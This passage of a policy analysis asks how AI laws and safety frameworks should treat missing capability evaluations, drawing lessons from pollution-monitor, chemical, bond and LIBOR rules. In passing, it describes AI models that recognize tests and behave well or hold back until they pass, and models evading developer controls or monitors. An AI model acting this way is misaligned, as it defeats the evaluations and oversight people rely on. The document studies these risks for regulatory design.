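| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or licensed organizations, plus embedded evaluators | The risk is unacceptable, or the model is too capable for its safeguards | Outline in an essay |

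#### Approval before release

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer may not release a model without approval. If no adequate evaluation exists and the regulator is not satisfied, permission to proceed is suspended, and the developer bears the burden of proof. Hashim and colleagues describe this as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach.

Others have proposed the same principle. The think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that private auditors or the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), verify before release that a model has sufficient guardrails. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require high-risk systems to be shown safe in isolated government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan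 is a framework for legislation, not yet a bill.

When release must wait for a government evaluation, an understaffed regulator could hold back a harmless model by being slow. One answer is to let the developer release its model if the government misses a deadline for finishing the evaluation, as in an industry blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses. The institute points out that such an evaluation requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release.

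A law that requires approval for every model becomes lenient if developers can proceed once a 90-day deadline passes, because a model can then be released without being evaluated. This will happen most often for the capabilities that are hardest to test. A better version would let the developer proceed after the deadline only with the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. Slow officials could then delay a release only for a limited time, and the public would still be protected if a test took too long.

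#### Standards and government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That puts at least the initial burden of proof on the developer, which would have to meet government standards.

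How the draft would treat a missing evaluation depends on those standards, which do not exist yet. If a standard requires a developer to show that a capability is absent, a missing test counts against the developer. If it requires only that certain named tests be run, the developer could comply by running saturated tests. Embedded evaluators would at least know whether a test was missing because nobody could build it or because nobody had tried. Outsiders now have to guess this from the developer's account.

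Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Jacobs describes the emergency powers as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Until the other measures took effect, the government would have to find such a danger before it could act, and a developer could continue even if it could not rule one out.

The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this liability does not depend on fault, a missing evaluation is no defense. A company whose model broke into someone's network would owe damages even if no test could have predicted the break-in. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and the company could reply that nobody knew how to run the test. But liability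 comes too late for the worst harms, because it applies after the harm is done and no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

#### Proof of imminent danger

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Independent organizations would have reviewed companies' practices. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, called it a "visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement powers. The revised version still lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standard, so a developer would not violate one by lacking an evaluation.

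Anthropic's draft bill was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The government would then have to make its case to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

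A rule that requires the government to show that a catastrophe is imminent leaves it least able to act when uncertainty is greatest, as OpenAI's experience with Astra illustrates. On 7 August, the company's doubts were a good reason to restrict its own work with the model. But a government lawyer could hardly have told a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, because the tests were preliminary and Astra was still inside the company. By the time better tests confirmed the capability, OpenAI was two days from release and could point to its safeguards.

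The high standard makes sense for a permanent ban because blocking a model can cost a company billions of dollars, officials might abuse an easier power to punish companies they dislike, and a court has to explain its decision. These reasons are weaker for a hold of a few weeks while somebody finishes an evaluation, because a mistake costs much less. Legislators could set a low standard for a short hold and require more evidence for each extension.

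#### Amodei's change of position

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed much stronger powers. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Through a well-defined administrative process, the government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was "unacceptable." HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that an agency would also set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements and block models that exceeded a threshold without meeting its requirements, even if they posed no imminent risk.

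This would solve the problem with Astra, since a model can pose an unacceptable risk before anything is imminent. But it would not settle who has to show that a model has passed a threshold. If the agency must show it, the developer still benefits when an evaluation is missing. The mandatory risk assessments might shift the burden to the developer, but thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a report that a company could not game. HotAir objects that the outside auditors are too close to Anthropic to be independent. That objection would matter less if government staff did the evaluations, which Amodei's plan allows.

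None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In the meantime, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

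### Safety cases

Researchers have worked out more fully than legislators what should happen when evidence is missing. In a safety case, the developer must argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and a regulator or other reviewer decides whether the argument succeeds. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform led to 167 deaths.

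*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments for an AI model's safety. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The developer of M would naturally start with inability. Without the expert study, that argument loses its main support, so the developer has to argue that its filters would stop an attacker even if M had the capability. The safety case can succeed without the study if people who attack the filters keep failing. If they get through, neither argument works and M stays unreleased.

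A safety case needs no special rule for a missing evaluation, because a claim without evidence carries no weight. The developer may substitute any other good evidence, which makes a safety case more flexible than a rule that requires a particular test.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had assumed that the type was safe because it had flown for decades. The project was signed off even though they had left many of the listed hazards open or unclassified. An AI company could easily make the same assumption about a new model if its earlier models had caused no disasters.

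The best protection is a reviewer who can reject a safety case and who treats every unresolved question as a reason to do so. A developer's internal safety committee is poorly placed to do this if the company's leadership can overrule it. Even a strong outside reviewer would need a standard for deciding, for example, whether a 2 percent chance of a dangerous capability is low enough, and safety cases do not supply one.

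### Halting when the assumptions fail

In a second paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind every evaluation. These include, for example, that the developer has thought of the main ways a model could do harm, that its proxy tests track the real danger, and that its testers have brought out what the model can do. A developer that could not defend its assumptions adequately would have to halt development, just as it would if the evaluation had found an unacceptable danger.

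The reason for the rule is that a clean result means little if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to justify its decision about GPT-5.3-Codex by writing down that a model's TerminalBench score indicates whether it has long-range autonomy, and then giving evidence for this. OpenAI described no such evidence, so the decision would have failed at that step, before anyone argued about the score.

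But Barnett and Thiergart also think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well. Taken literally, their rule would stop most frontier development, including work on harmless models. In the earlier example, a halt made sense only if the chance of danger exceeded 40 percent, and an unjustified assumption doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near that high. Someone who expects far greater harm will accept a halt at a much lower probability, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the harm.

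The duty to declare assumptions is useful even to people who reject the halt. A regulator could require strong safeguards when an assumption fails and use the halt only for capabilities that no available safeguard can contain. Declared assumptions would also help in California, where a developer that declared one without any basis would risk making a misleading statement.

### Rules that need no evaluation

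In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable AI agents that plan over long periods much better than people do, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them. They say safety tests are unlikely to reveal such an agent's dangerous tendencies, because it could recognize the test and behave well until it passed.

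This is the harshest default rule, since no evaluation result would lift the prohibition. It is also hard to apply, because a regulator would have to know in advance which agents count as sufficiently capable, and that also requires measurement. Cohen and colleagues suggest estimating capability from the resources that go into an agent. Such estimates would be rough, but a model cannot influence them by underperforming.

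In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but he expects contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Computing power is much easier to measure. But a limit also slows safe research, and a company that finds a more efficient method can make dangerous progress without exceeding the limit.

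Amodei's plan contains a milder rule of this type. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The rule would depend only on whether the model was significantly more capable than earlier models, not on whether it had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic already judges whether a model is significantly more capable when it decides whether to publish a separate risk analysis. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and would like a longer wait.

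The period would also give evaluators time. OpenAI needed 25 days to reach a finding about Astra's hacking ability, so 60 days would often be enough for a test of that kind. It would be too short for one like the laboratory trial in biology, which took more than a year. The restriction covers only the use of a model to build its successors, so the company could still sell the model to the public on the first day unless another rule prevented it.

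## Missing measurements in pollution, chemicals and finance rules

Unlike most AI laws, older rules for power plants, chemicals and loans often specify what happens when a measurement is missing, because monitors break, companies lack data, and published figures stop appearing. A missing measurement can cost a borrower a fraction of a percentage point in interest or keep a product off the market.

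### A broken monitor at a power plant

Many US power plants continuously measure the sulfur dioxide in their smokestacks. Under the federal Acid Rain Program, a plant must fill in substitute values for the hours when its monitor is broken. Otherwise it could save money by leaving those hours out, because it must hold an allowance for every ton it emits. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives the current text of the rules, which are in Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations.

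The substitute depends on how long the outage lasts and on the monitor's availability, which is roughly the percentage of the plant's operating hours for which the monitor has produced valid data. Suppose a monitor read 400 parts per million just before it failed and 420 just after its repair. In its last 720 valid hours, 90 percent of the readings were no higher than 520, 95 percent were no higher than 560, and the highest was 700. The plant's maximum potential concentration, the most its fuel could produce, is 2,000. For each missing hour, the plant reports these values:

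| Monitor's availability | 6-hour outage | 12-hour outage | 30-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 410 | 410 | 520 |
| 92 percent | 410 | 560 | 560 |
| 85 percent | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 75 percent | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A plant with a reliable monitor and a short outage reports the average of the readings before and after the gap, which is a fair estimate. A plant whose monitor has a poor record must assume the worst case. If the true concentration stayed at 410, a plant whose monitor was available 75 percent of the time would report almost five times as much pollution as it emitted during the outage.

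The value a plant must report also depends on how long the outage lasts. At 97 percent availability, the plant can report 410 for each hour of an outage of up to 24 hours. If the outage lasts 25 hours, the plant must report 520 for all 25, which makes the total about 32 percent higher than for a 24-hour outage. A long outage also lowers the monitor's availability, which may move the plant into a band with harsher rules.

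A plant can avoid reporting the highest values by showing that its pollution controls worked during the outage. Suppose the 700 reading came while the controls were running, and the plant expects them to keep the concentration below 600. At 75 percent availability, it may then report the higher of 600 and 1.25 times 700, so it reports 875 instead of 2,000. This is similar to letting M's developer release the model because its filters work, although nobody knows what M can do. But the plant still has to report a value higher than any recent reading.

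The substitute values can still allow underreporting. Suppose a plant's controls fail for six hours and the concentration reaches 1,500 while its monitor is broken. If the plant has a good record, it could still report 410. The regulator can tolerate this because such a plant has few hours of missing data, and those hours contribute little to its annual total.

The cautious substitute for a missing measurement is sometimes a low number. In calculations that use oxygen readings, less oxygen in the stack gas generally means that the plant burned more fuel, so the plant must substitute a low reading after a long monitor outage. To write this rule, regulators had to know whether a reading that was too high or too low would hide pollution.

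### Chemicals that nobody has tested

The US Toxic Substances Control Act originally made it hard for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get data on a chemical. Before requiring tests, the agency had to find that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk," according to an older text of the U.S. Code's *Testing of chemical substances and mixtures*. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, called this a Catch-22 because the agency needed information about a chemical's risk before it could order the tests that would provide it. The wording of the law supports this point. The EPA could also order tests if a company would make a chemical in large quantities and expose many people or the environment to it, but this did not cover dangerous chemicals made in small amounts.

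The old rule for restricting new chemicals had the same weakness. The environmental lawyer Rawson (1994) explained that the EPA could propose limits only if it lacked the information to evaluate a chemical and could also point to a possible risk or to large-scale production and exposure. It therefore could not propose limits on a chemical it knew nothing about if the company planned to make only small quantities.

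Congress changed this in 2016. Under the current U.S. Code, if the EPA lacks the information to make "a reasoned evaluation" of a new chemical's effects, that alone requires it to issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The company may produce the chemical while it develops the missing data, but only within the order's limits. The agency can also order new tests when it needs them to review a new chemical, without first finding a risk.

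If the old law had applied to M, a regulator would have needed some sign of danger before it could restrict the model or demand the expert study. M's score of 74 percent on the quick questions might have been enough, but for a capability with no test at all, the regulator would probably have had no such sign. Under the 2016 rule, the missing study would itself be a reason to restrict M.

The EPA can reasonably be required to set limits against a risk that it has just said it cannot evaluate, because the harm from a chemical depends on exposure as well as toxicity. The agency can restrict how much of a chemical reaches workers or rivers without knowing exactly how toxic it is. OpenAI did something similar when it first gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work.

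A rule like this can delay harmless products. The EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical and can extend this by up to 90 more. If it misses the deadline, it must normally refund the company's fees, but not if it certifies that the company withheld required information or otherwise unduly delayed the review. Whether or not it pays a refund, the EPA must still reach a decision, and the company must wait for it. Before 2016, the company could start production once the review period ended, unless the agency had acted. The change removed the danger of approval by default, but it made companies bear most of the cost of slow reviews, since a refund hardly compensates for months of lost sales.

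The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, has a stricter rule. REACH is based on the precautionary principle (European Union, 2025), which roughly means that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection. Article 5, titled *No data, no market* (2014), prohibits companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it, if registration is required. According to the Irish regulator HSA's *Registration*, this generally applies from one tonne a year, and companies must supply more data as the quantity grows. They must collect the data and assess the hazards themselves.

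The American rule lets a company sell a poorly understood chemical within limits while it collects the data, whereas the European rule, "no data, no market", bars sales until the company has the data. The European rule works because laboratories know how to carry out the standard tests. If it required data that nobody could produce, it would become a permanent ban.

Registration also does not prove that a substance is safe or that the data are good. The company prepares its own file, so the quality of the data depends on whether somebody checks the file. An AI law that required a set of test results would have the same problem unless it also required evidence that each test can still separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

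### Bonds with a penalty for missing data

A sustainability-linked bond is a debt whose terms change, usually through a higher interest rate, if the borrower misses an environmental or social target. Uruguay has $2.2 billion of such debt outstanding at 5.75 percent interest, according to *Uruguay's Sovereign Sustainability-Linked Bond (SSLB) 2026 Annual Report* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Economy and Finance. Uruguay promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output to at least 50 percent below the 1990 level by 2025, and to have at least as much native forest as in 2012.

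The interest rate rises by 0.15 percentage points for each target Uruguay misses, which costs $3.3 million a year on the full amount, and falls by as much for each target it beats by a set margin. In 2024, emissions per unit of output were 48 percent below the 1990 level, two points short of the target, so the country had a real chance of paying the penalty. Uruguay is due to publish the 2025 results in May 2027.

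Under *Uruguay's Sovereign Sustainability-Linked Bond (SSLB) Framework*, if Uruguay cannot calculate, report or verify a result satisfactorily and on time, "for any reason," the bond's interest rate rises as if the country had missed the target. This strict rule applies whether the ministry was careless or unlucky. It avoids a dispute over fault and seems fair when the penalty is this small. Halting a company's main product for a failure that nobody could have prevented would be much harsher.

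For the bond, Uruguay also arranged to measure its emissions faster. Countries in its position normally report every two years, and their final verified figures arrive about three and a half years after the end of the year they cover. Uruguay promised annual figures, verified by the United Nations Development Programme, within about one year and five months. The old delay was therefore at least partly avoidable. AI developers may also be able to shorten some of their evaluations, though a laboratory trial still has to give novices enough time to learn and make mistakes.

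Clauses like Uruguay's are common. CMS's *Impacts on the characteristics of the financing* (2025), from an international law firm, examined 215 sustainability-linked bonds and found that more than half also apply the penalty if the borrower fails to assess its indicator or publish the report. The penalty can also apply when an outside reviewer expresses reservations, which covers results that exist but can't be fully trusted. The industry's voluntary standard, ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024), recommends that borrowers explain any fallback they have but does not prescribe one.

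Some sustainability-linked bonds penalize a borrower more for failing to report on its target than for missing it. Failing to report on the indicator typically counts as a default after a short grace period, unless the contract makes an exception, while missing the target normally does not, according to Free Writings' *Capital Markets Insights Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2023). A default could let investors demand their money back early, so under such terms a borrower would rather report bad results than none. Free Writings suggests considering a higher interest rate, instead of default, as the penalty for not reporting.

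Borrowers may also be able to change their commitments. Reorg (2023), which analyzes corporate debt, found that nearly all the bonds it reviewed from the first half of that year let the borrower amend its indicators or targets, and that more than half of these required oversight by an outside verifier. Uruguay's framework also allows revisions, but they do not affect bonds already issued. Safety frameworks could similarly protect the people who rely on them by not applying revisions to existing commitments.

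### When LIBOR ended

LIBOR was an interest rate meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral, based on figures that a group of them submitted. More than $200 trillion worth of contracts used the US dollar version, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023). After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks made far fewer of these loans, so the submissions were based on less and less real borrowing. Some banks had also manipulated the rate. LIBOR still produced a number every day, but it became less useful as a measurement, much like a saturated evaluation.

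In 2017, the British regulator announced that the remaining banks would support LIBOR only until the end of 2021. The main dollar rates lasted until June 2023. Despite the long notice, many contracts that ran past June 2023 had no workable replacement rate, and Congress passed a law in 2022 to deal with them.

If a contract named a clear and practicable replacement, the law left the contract unchanged. Otherwise, it inserted a rate that the Federal Reserve had selected, based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt. If a contract gave a particular person the power to choose a replacement, that person could still do so, but the Federal Reserve's rate applied automatically if they missed the deadline.

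Many of the old fallbacks were useless because they depended on LIBOR or on the banks behind it. Some required polling banks for their rates, even though LIBOR was ending partly because banks had so little of the relevant borrowing to report. Mayer Brown's *Fed Adopts Final Rule Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022) explains that the law canceled this polling requirement for one group of notes. AI developers could make the same mistake by replacing one set of test questions with another when a model recognizes tests and holds back. Records of the model's real work would be a better fallback.

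The replacement was supposed to leave lenders and borrowers roughly where they had been. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was because it is a rate for secured loans, so the law adds a fixed amount to it. For three-month LIBOR, this is 0.26161 percentage points, according to the rule on BankersOnline. On a $10 million loan, that is $26,161 a year, which the lender would otherwise lose. One of the law's stated purposes is to prevent litigation, so it also protects people who use the Federal Reserve's rate from being sued over that choice.

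### Three design choices

These rules differ in whether the consequence of a missing measurement can vary in severity, whether anyone has to decide on that consequence, and whether the substitute for the measurement is cautious or neutral.

| Rule | Consequence | Who decides | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant monitors | Grows with the length of the outage and the monitor's record | Nobody; the plant follows a formula | Neutral for short gaps with a good record, otherwise cautious |
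| New chemicals in the US | Ranges from limits to a ban | The EPA must act but chooses the limits | Cautious |
| "No data, no market" | No sale, though small producers owe less data | Nobody; the ban applies automatically | Cautious |
| Uruguay's bond | Full penalty for each missing result | Nobody; the contract sets the penalty | Cautious |
| LIBOR law | One replacement rate for each type of contract | A person named in the contract, or the law after the deadline | Neutral |

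A consequence that comes in degrees avoids treating one missed test like a habit of missing them. Suppose M's developer could not complete the expert study before release. A framework might let it sell M with strong filters. If the study were still missing when the next model was ready, the developer could offer that model only to vetted customers, and if it had no study for a third model either, it would have to hold that one back. This would be more complicated than a single strict default, and the developer would need to know the steps in advance. But a halt is easier to justify after repeated failures than after the first. (It would also change the developer's reasons to invest in better tests.)

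Automatic rules prevent a company from choosing its interpretation after it has seen the results, but they can't take account of unusual facts as a regulator with discretion can. The LIBOR law combines the two, and its approach would suit AI companies well. A safety committee could have until a fixed date to find adequate substitute evidence, after which the strict default would apply if it had found none. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to decide, before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, what evidence would show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, or else apply the safeguards.

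The neutral substitute is the part of the LIBOR law that fits AI least well. A lender's loss from a slightly wrong interest rate is the borrower's gain, so it makes sense to choose a rate that favors neither side. But if a developer wrongly assumes that M is harmless, the developer gains while strangers may die.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Part 75 can require a plant to assume worst-case emissions because engineers can calculate them. No more sulfur can leave the smokestack than was in the fuel, so a plant can work out its maximum potential concentration from the fuel's sulfur and energy content. If a monitor has no valid history, the plant has to use that maximum from the start, according to J. J. Keller's *Initial missing data procedures*. A monitor with no valid history is the closest parallel to a capability that nobody has ever measured.

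An AI model has no such maximum. A model that scores 100 percent on a test may be capable of more than the test can measure. The computing power used to build a model is only a rough guide to its ability, because two models built with the same amount can differ greatly. If a developer had to assume the highest imaginable ability, it would have to apply every safeguard in its framework for every untested capability, including a halt to development. A framework would have to set its own ceiling, for example by assuming that an untested model has reached the next threshold above the one its predecessor reached. That ceiling would be a policy choice, and a model could turn out to be more dangerous than the ceiling allows for.

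Past readings are also less useful for AI. A plant that burns the same fuel today as last week will probably emit similar amounts, so its highest reading in 720 hours is a cautious estimate of a missing one. A new model is supposed to be more capable than the last one, so the highest earlier score is more likely to be too low than too high. AI developers also have far fewer readings. If a developer releases three models a year, one missed evaluation lowers its "availability" to 67 percent, which would put it in the harshest band.

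Part 75 is also designed for temporary gaps. Technicians know what a working sulfur dioxide monitor looks like and can repair or replace a broken one, and measuring the gas doesn't change its behavior. OpenAI had no adequate instrument for measuring long-range autonomy, and its models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

A new chemical is more like a new AI model than a power plant is, because neither the chemical nor the model has a history of use. But chemists usually know which tests to run, so the limits in an EPA order can last until the company has the results. A similar order for AI might have no clear end date, because the right tests may not be known. A regulator could review the limits every six months and loosen them if use under those limits had produced good evidence of safety.

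## How the default rule affects the incentive to build evaluations

An AI developer that lacks an evaluation often has to pay someone to invent it, whereas a power plant with a broken monitor can buy a new one. The default rule determines what the developer gains by paying for that work.

### When a test is worth its price

Suppose that a valid evaluation costs *k*, the safeguards cost *S*, and the model is over the threshold with probability *q*. The evaluation is always right, and the developer looks only at its own costs. If it tests, it pays *k*, and it also pays *S* if the model turns out to be over the threshold. Its expected cost is

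*k* + *qS*.

Under the lenient default, a developer that does not test pays nothing, so it does not test. Under the strict default, it pays *S* if it does not test. Testing is then cheaper when *k* + *qS* is less than *S*, or in other words when

*k* < (1 − *q*)*S*.

The right-hand side is the probability that the test clears the model, multiplied by the cost of the safeguards that the developer then avoids.

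Suppose the safeguards cost 100, the evaluation costs 20, and *q* is the probability that the evaluation shows the safeguards are needed. If *q* is 0.3, testing costs 50 on average, including the safeguards when they are needed, so the developer tests. If *q* is 0.9, testing costs 110 on average, so the developer skips the test and applies the safeguards. The developer's choice switches when *q* is 0.8.

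Skipping the test at 0.9 is reasonable, because the safeguards are in place and the test would probably only confirm that the model needs them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the safeguards prevent harm worth 50 times their cost if the model is dangerous. Then, under the strict default, the developer's cheapest choice is also the best one for everybody at both probabilities. Under the lenient default, a developer with a *q* of 0.3 saves 50 by not testing and exposes others to an expected harm of 1,500.

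The strict default is too demanding when a model is almost certainly harmless. If *q* is 0.1 percent, the expected harm is 5, which is less than the price of the test, but the developer still has to test or apply safeguards. A framework could exempt models that are clearly weaker than one that has already passed a valid test.

The incentive also weakens once the developer has built the safeguards. Suppose most of the 100 went into developing a filter, and using it on the next model costs only 15. At a *q* of 0.3, a test would save 10.5 on average, so the developer no longer has a reason to pay 20 for it. This may help explain why, almost seven months after the launch, OpenAI still described GPT-5.3-Codex as a model it had "treated as" High in hacking.

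### Suspending the duty or the release

If the duty to apply safeguards is suspended until a test exists, the developer bears no burden in the meantime, just as under the lenient default. Building the test reinstates the developer's duty.

When permission to release is on hold, the whole value of the release, *V*, depends on the test. The developer tests if *k* is less than *V* − *qS*. The table uses *V* = 1,000.

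| Rule | Most the developer would pay for a test if *q* = 0.3 | Most it would pay if *q* = 0.9 | If nobody can build a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient default | 0 | 0 | Release without the safeguards |
| Suspended duty | 0 | 0 | Release without the safeguards |
| Strict default | 70 | 10 | Release with the safeguards |
| Suspended permission | 970 | 910 | No release |

The table covers the case where the developer's spending is certain to produce a test. Suppose instead that a research project costing 20 has a one in four chance of producing one. If *q* is 0.3, the project saves 17.5 on average under the strict default, so the developer does not start it. With permission on hold, the project is worth 242.5 and the developer starts at once. The strict default therefore gives a developer little reason to attempt a test that nobody yet knows how to build.

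Suspended permission is a costly way to get such a test. If the project fails, the developer loses 1,000 on a model it could have released with safeguards costing 100. The risk of that loss also gives the developer a strong reason to present a poor test as a good one.

### When a weak test pays

Now let the test miss a share *b* of dangerous models. The developer pays for safeguards only when the test catches a dangerous model, so its expected cost is

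*k* + *q*(1 − *b*)*S*.

The developer's expected cost of testing falls as the test's miss rate, *b*, rises. If the probability that the model is dangerous, *q*, is 0.3, a perfect test costs the developer 50, and a test that misses half of the dangerous models costs it 35. At a *q* of 0.9, the weak test costs 65, which is less than the safeguards cost, so the developer prefers to test. It then releases a dangerous model without safeguards 45 percent of the time, whereas with no test available it would have applied the safeguards every time. At this *q*, the developer prefers testing whenever the miss rate is above about 11 percent.

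When a test gives a false alarm, the developer pays for safeguards that the model does not need. The developer therefore has a financial reason to look for faults in the test that make its models seem too dangerous, but not for faults that make them seem too safe. As a result, it can end up with a weak test even if it acts honestly.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 in biology shows how hard such cases are to judge. The company had treated the model as High, mainly to prepare itself for stronger successors. In March 2026, in an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it concluded from the laboratory trial with 153 novices that GPT-5 had not reached the threshold after all. It then classed a new model, GPT-5.4 mini, as below High because the two had similar biology scores. (Counting refusals as successes, the new model scored higher than GPT-5 on three of the four tests.)

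A strict default should end once there is good evidence, and OpenAI did not extend the conclusion to its stronger models. But the trial's main result could easily have been null even if the benefit was real, and the pooled analysis supports the decision better. OpenAI called the evidence "compelling" and thought the trial's limitations did not materially alter its relevance. That may be right, but OpenAI stood to save money on safeguards when it judged how much a null result proved.

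A validity standard would reduce this problem by counting a test only if its miss rate is below a set limit. With a limit of 5 percent, testing at a *q* of 0.9 costs at least 105.5, and the developer goes back to applying the safeguards. To measure the miss rate, the developer needs reference models known to have the capability, as Kaur recommends, but these may not exist for a new capability.

Outside evaluators do not pay for the safeguards, so they save nothing when a test misses a dangerous model. They may still want the developer's next contract, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to choose and pay them. They also need enough time and access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow the model during long tasks with tools.

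An outside body can also approve the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the results. Otherwise a developer can run several tests and rely on the most favorable. If three independent tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models, at least one will clear a dangerous model 49 percent of the time. OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology would benefit from such approval, because OpenAI calls their thresholds preliminary and expects to change them as it learns more. Astra fell short of all four thresholds, but it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell package their genetic material. A small change to that threshold could decide whether the next model reaches it.

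Liability can remove the reward for weak tests. If the developer expects to pay more than 100 in damages for each dangerous model it releases without safeguards, a higher miss rate raises its costs. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to pay.

### Penalty defaults

Contract law faces a similar problem when a contract leaves something out. Courts usually fill the gap with a term that most parties would have wanted. In a 1989 article, the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party dislikes instead, so that this party has to disclose what it knows to avoid the term. They called this a penalty default.

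The English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) is a well-known example. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court did not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. The ruling gave a miller with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier could then take more care or charge more.

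The strict default can work in the same way. A developer usually knows more about its model than regulators or the public do. Under the lenient default, it can avoid the safeguards by keeping quiet, but under the strict default it has to produce evidence to avoid them. Its silence also becomes informative. If everybody knows that a valid test costs 20 and the safeguards cost 100, a developer that declines to test probably thinks the chance of danger is above 80 percent.

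The main objection is that a penalty can only make a party disclose information that it has or could reasonably obtain. The miller knew that his mill was idle, but OpenAI may not have known whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. If it did not know and could not reasonably have found out, a penalty could not make it disclose the answer and would only punish it for unavoidable ignorance.

The objection is strong against suspended permission, where the developer loses everything if no test is possible. It is much weaker against the strict default, because the "penalty" consists of safeguards that protect people from an ability the model may well have. The developer also often wrote the rule itself, so it can act on the rule more easily than many parties to ordinary contracts, who may never have heard of the default that applies to them.

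### One developer pays and all benefit

A good evaluation is useful to more than one developer. Suppose it costs 150, and three developers each have a model with a *q* of 0.3. Under the strict default, the test saves each of them 70 on average, or 210 in total, so it is worth building. But no developer will build it alone, because that would mean spending 150 to save 70. If they split the cost, each pays 50 for a net gain of 20, although each would still prefer the other two to pay.

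The three companies will share the cost only if all of them face the strict default. A competitor under the lenient default saves nothing by running the test, and would have to pay for safeguards if its model failed. A law that applies the strict default to the whole industry would therefore do more to encourage shared tests than one company's strict policy.

The laboratory trial in biology is the clearest real case of one developer using an evaluation that another helped fund. Anthropic contributed through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI later used the result to reclassify GPT-5. An industry body can collect money from its members in advance, which makes it harder for them to wait for each other to pay.

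Companies also contribute to shared tests in cheaper ways. OpenAI found that the automatic grader of SEC-bench Pro, a public test of how well models find software flaws, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. The company improved the grading and reported the change to the test's maintainer. In February, OpenAI wrote that it was working with outside groups to develop hacking evaluations. Neither account shows how much money the company has put into tests that its competitors can use.

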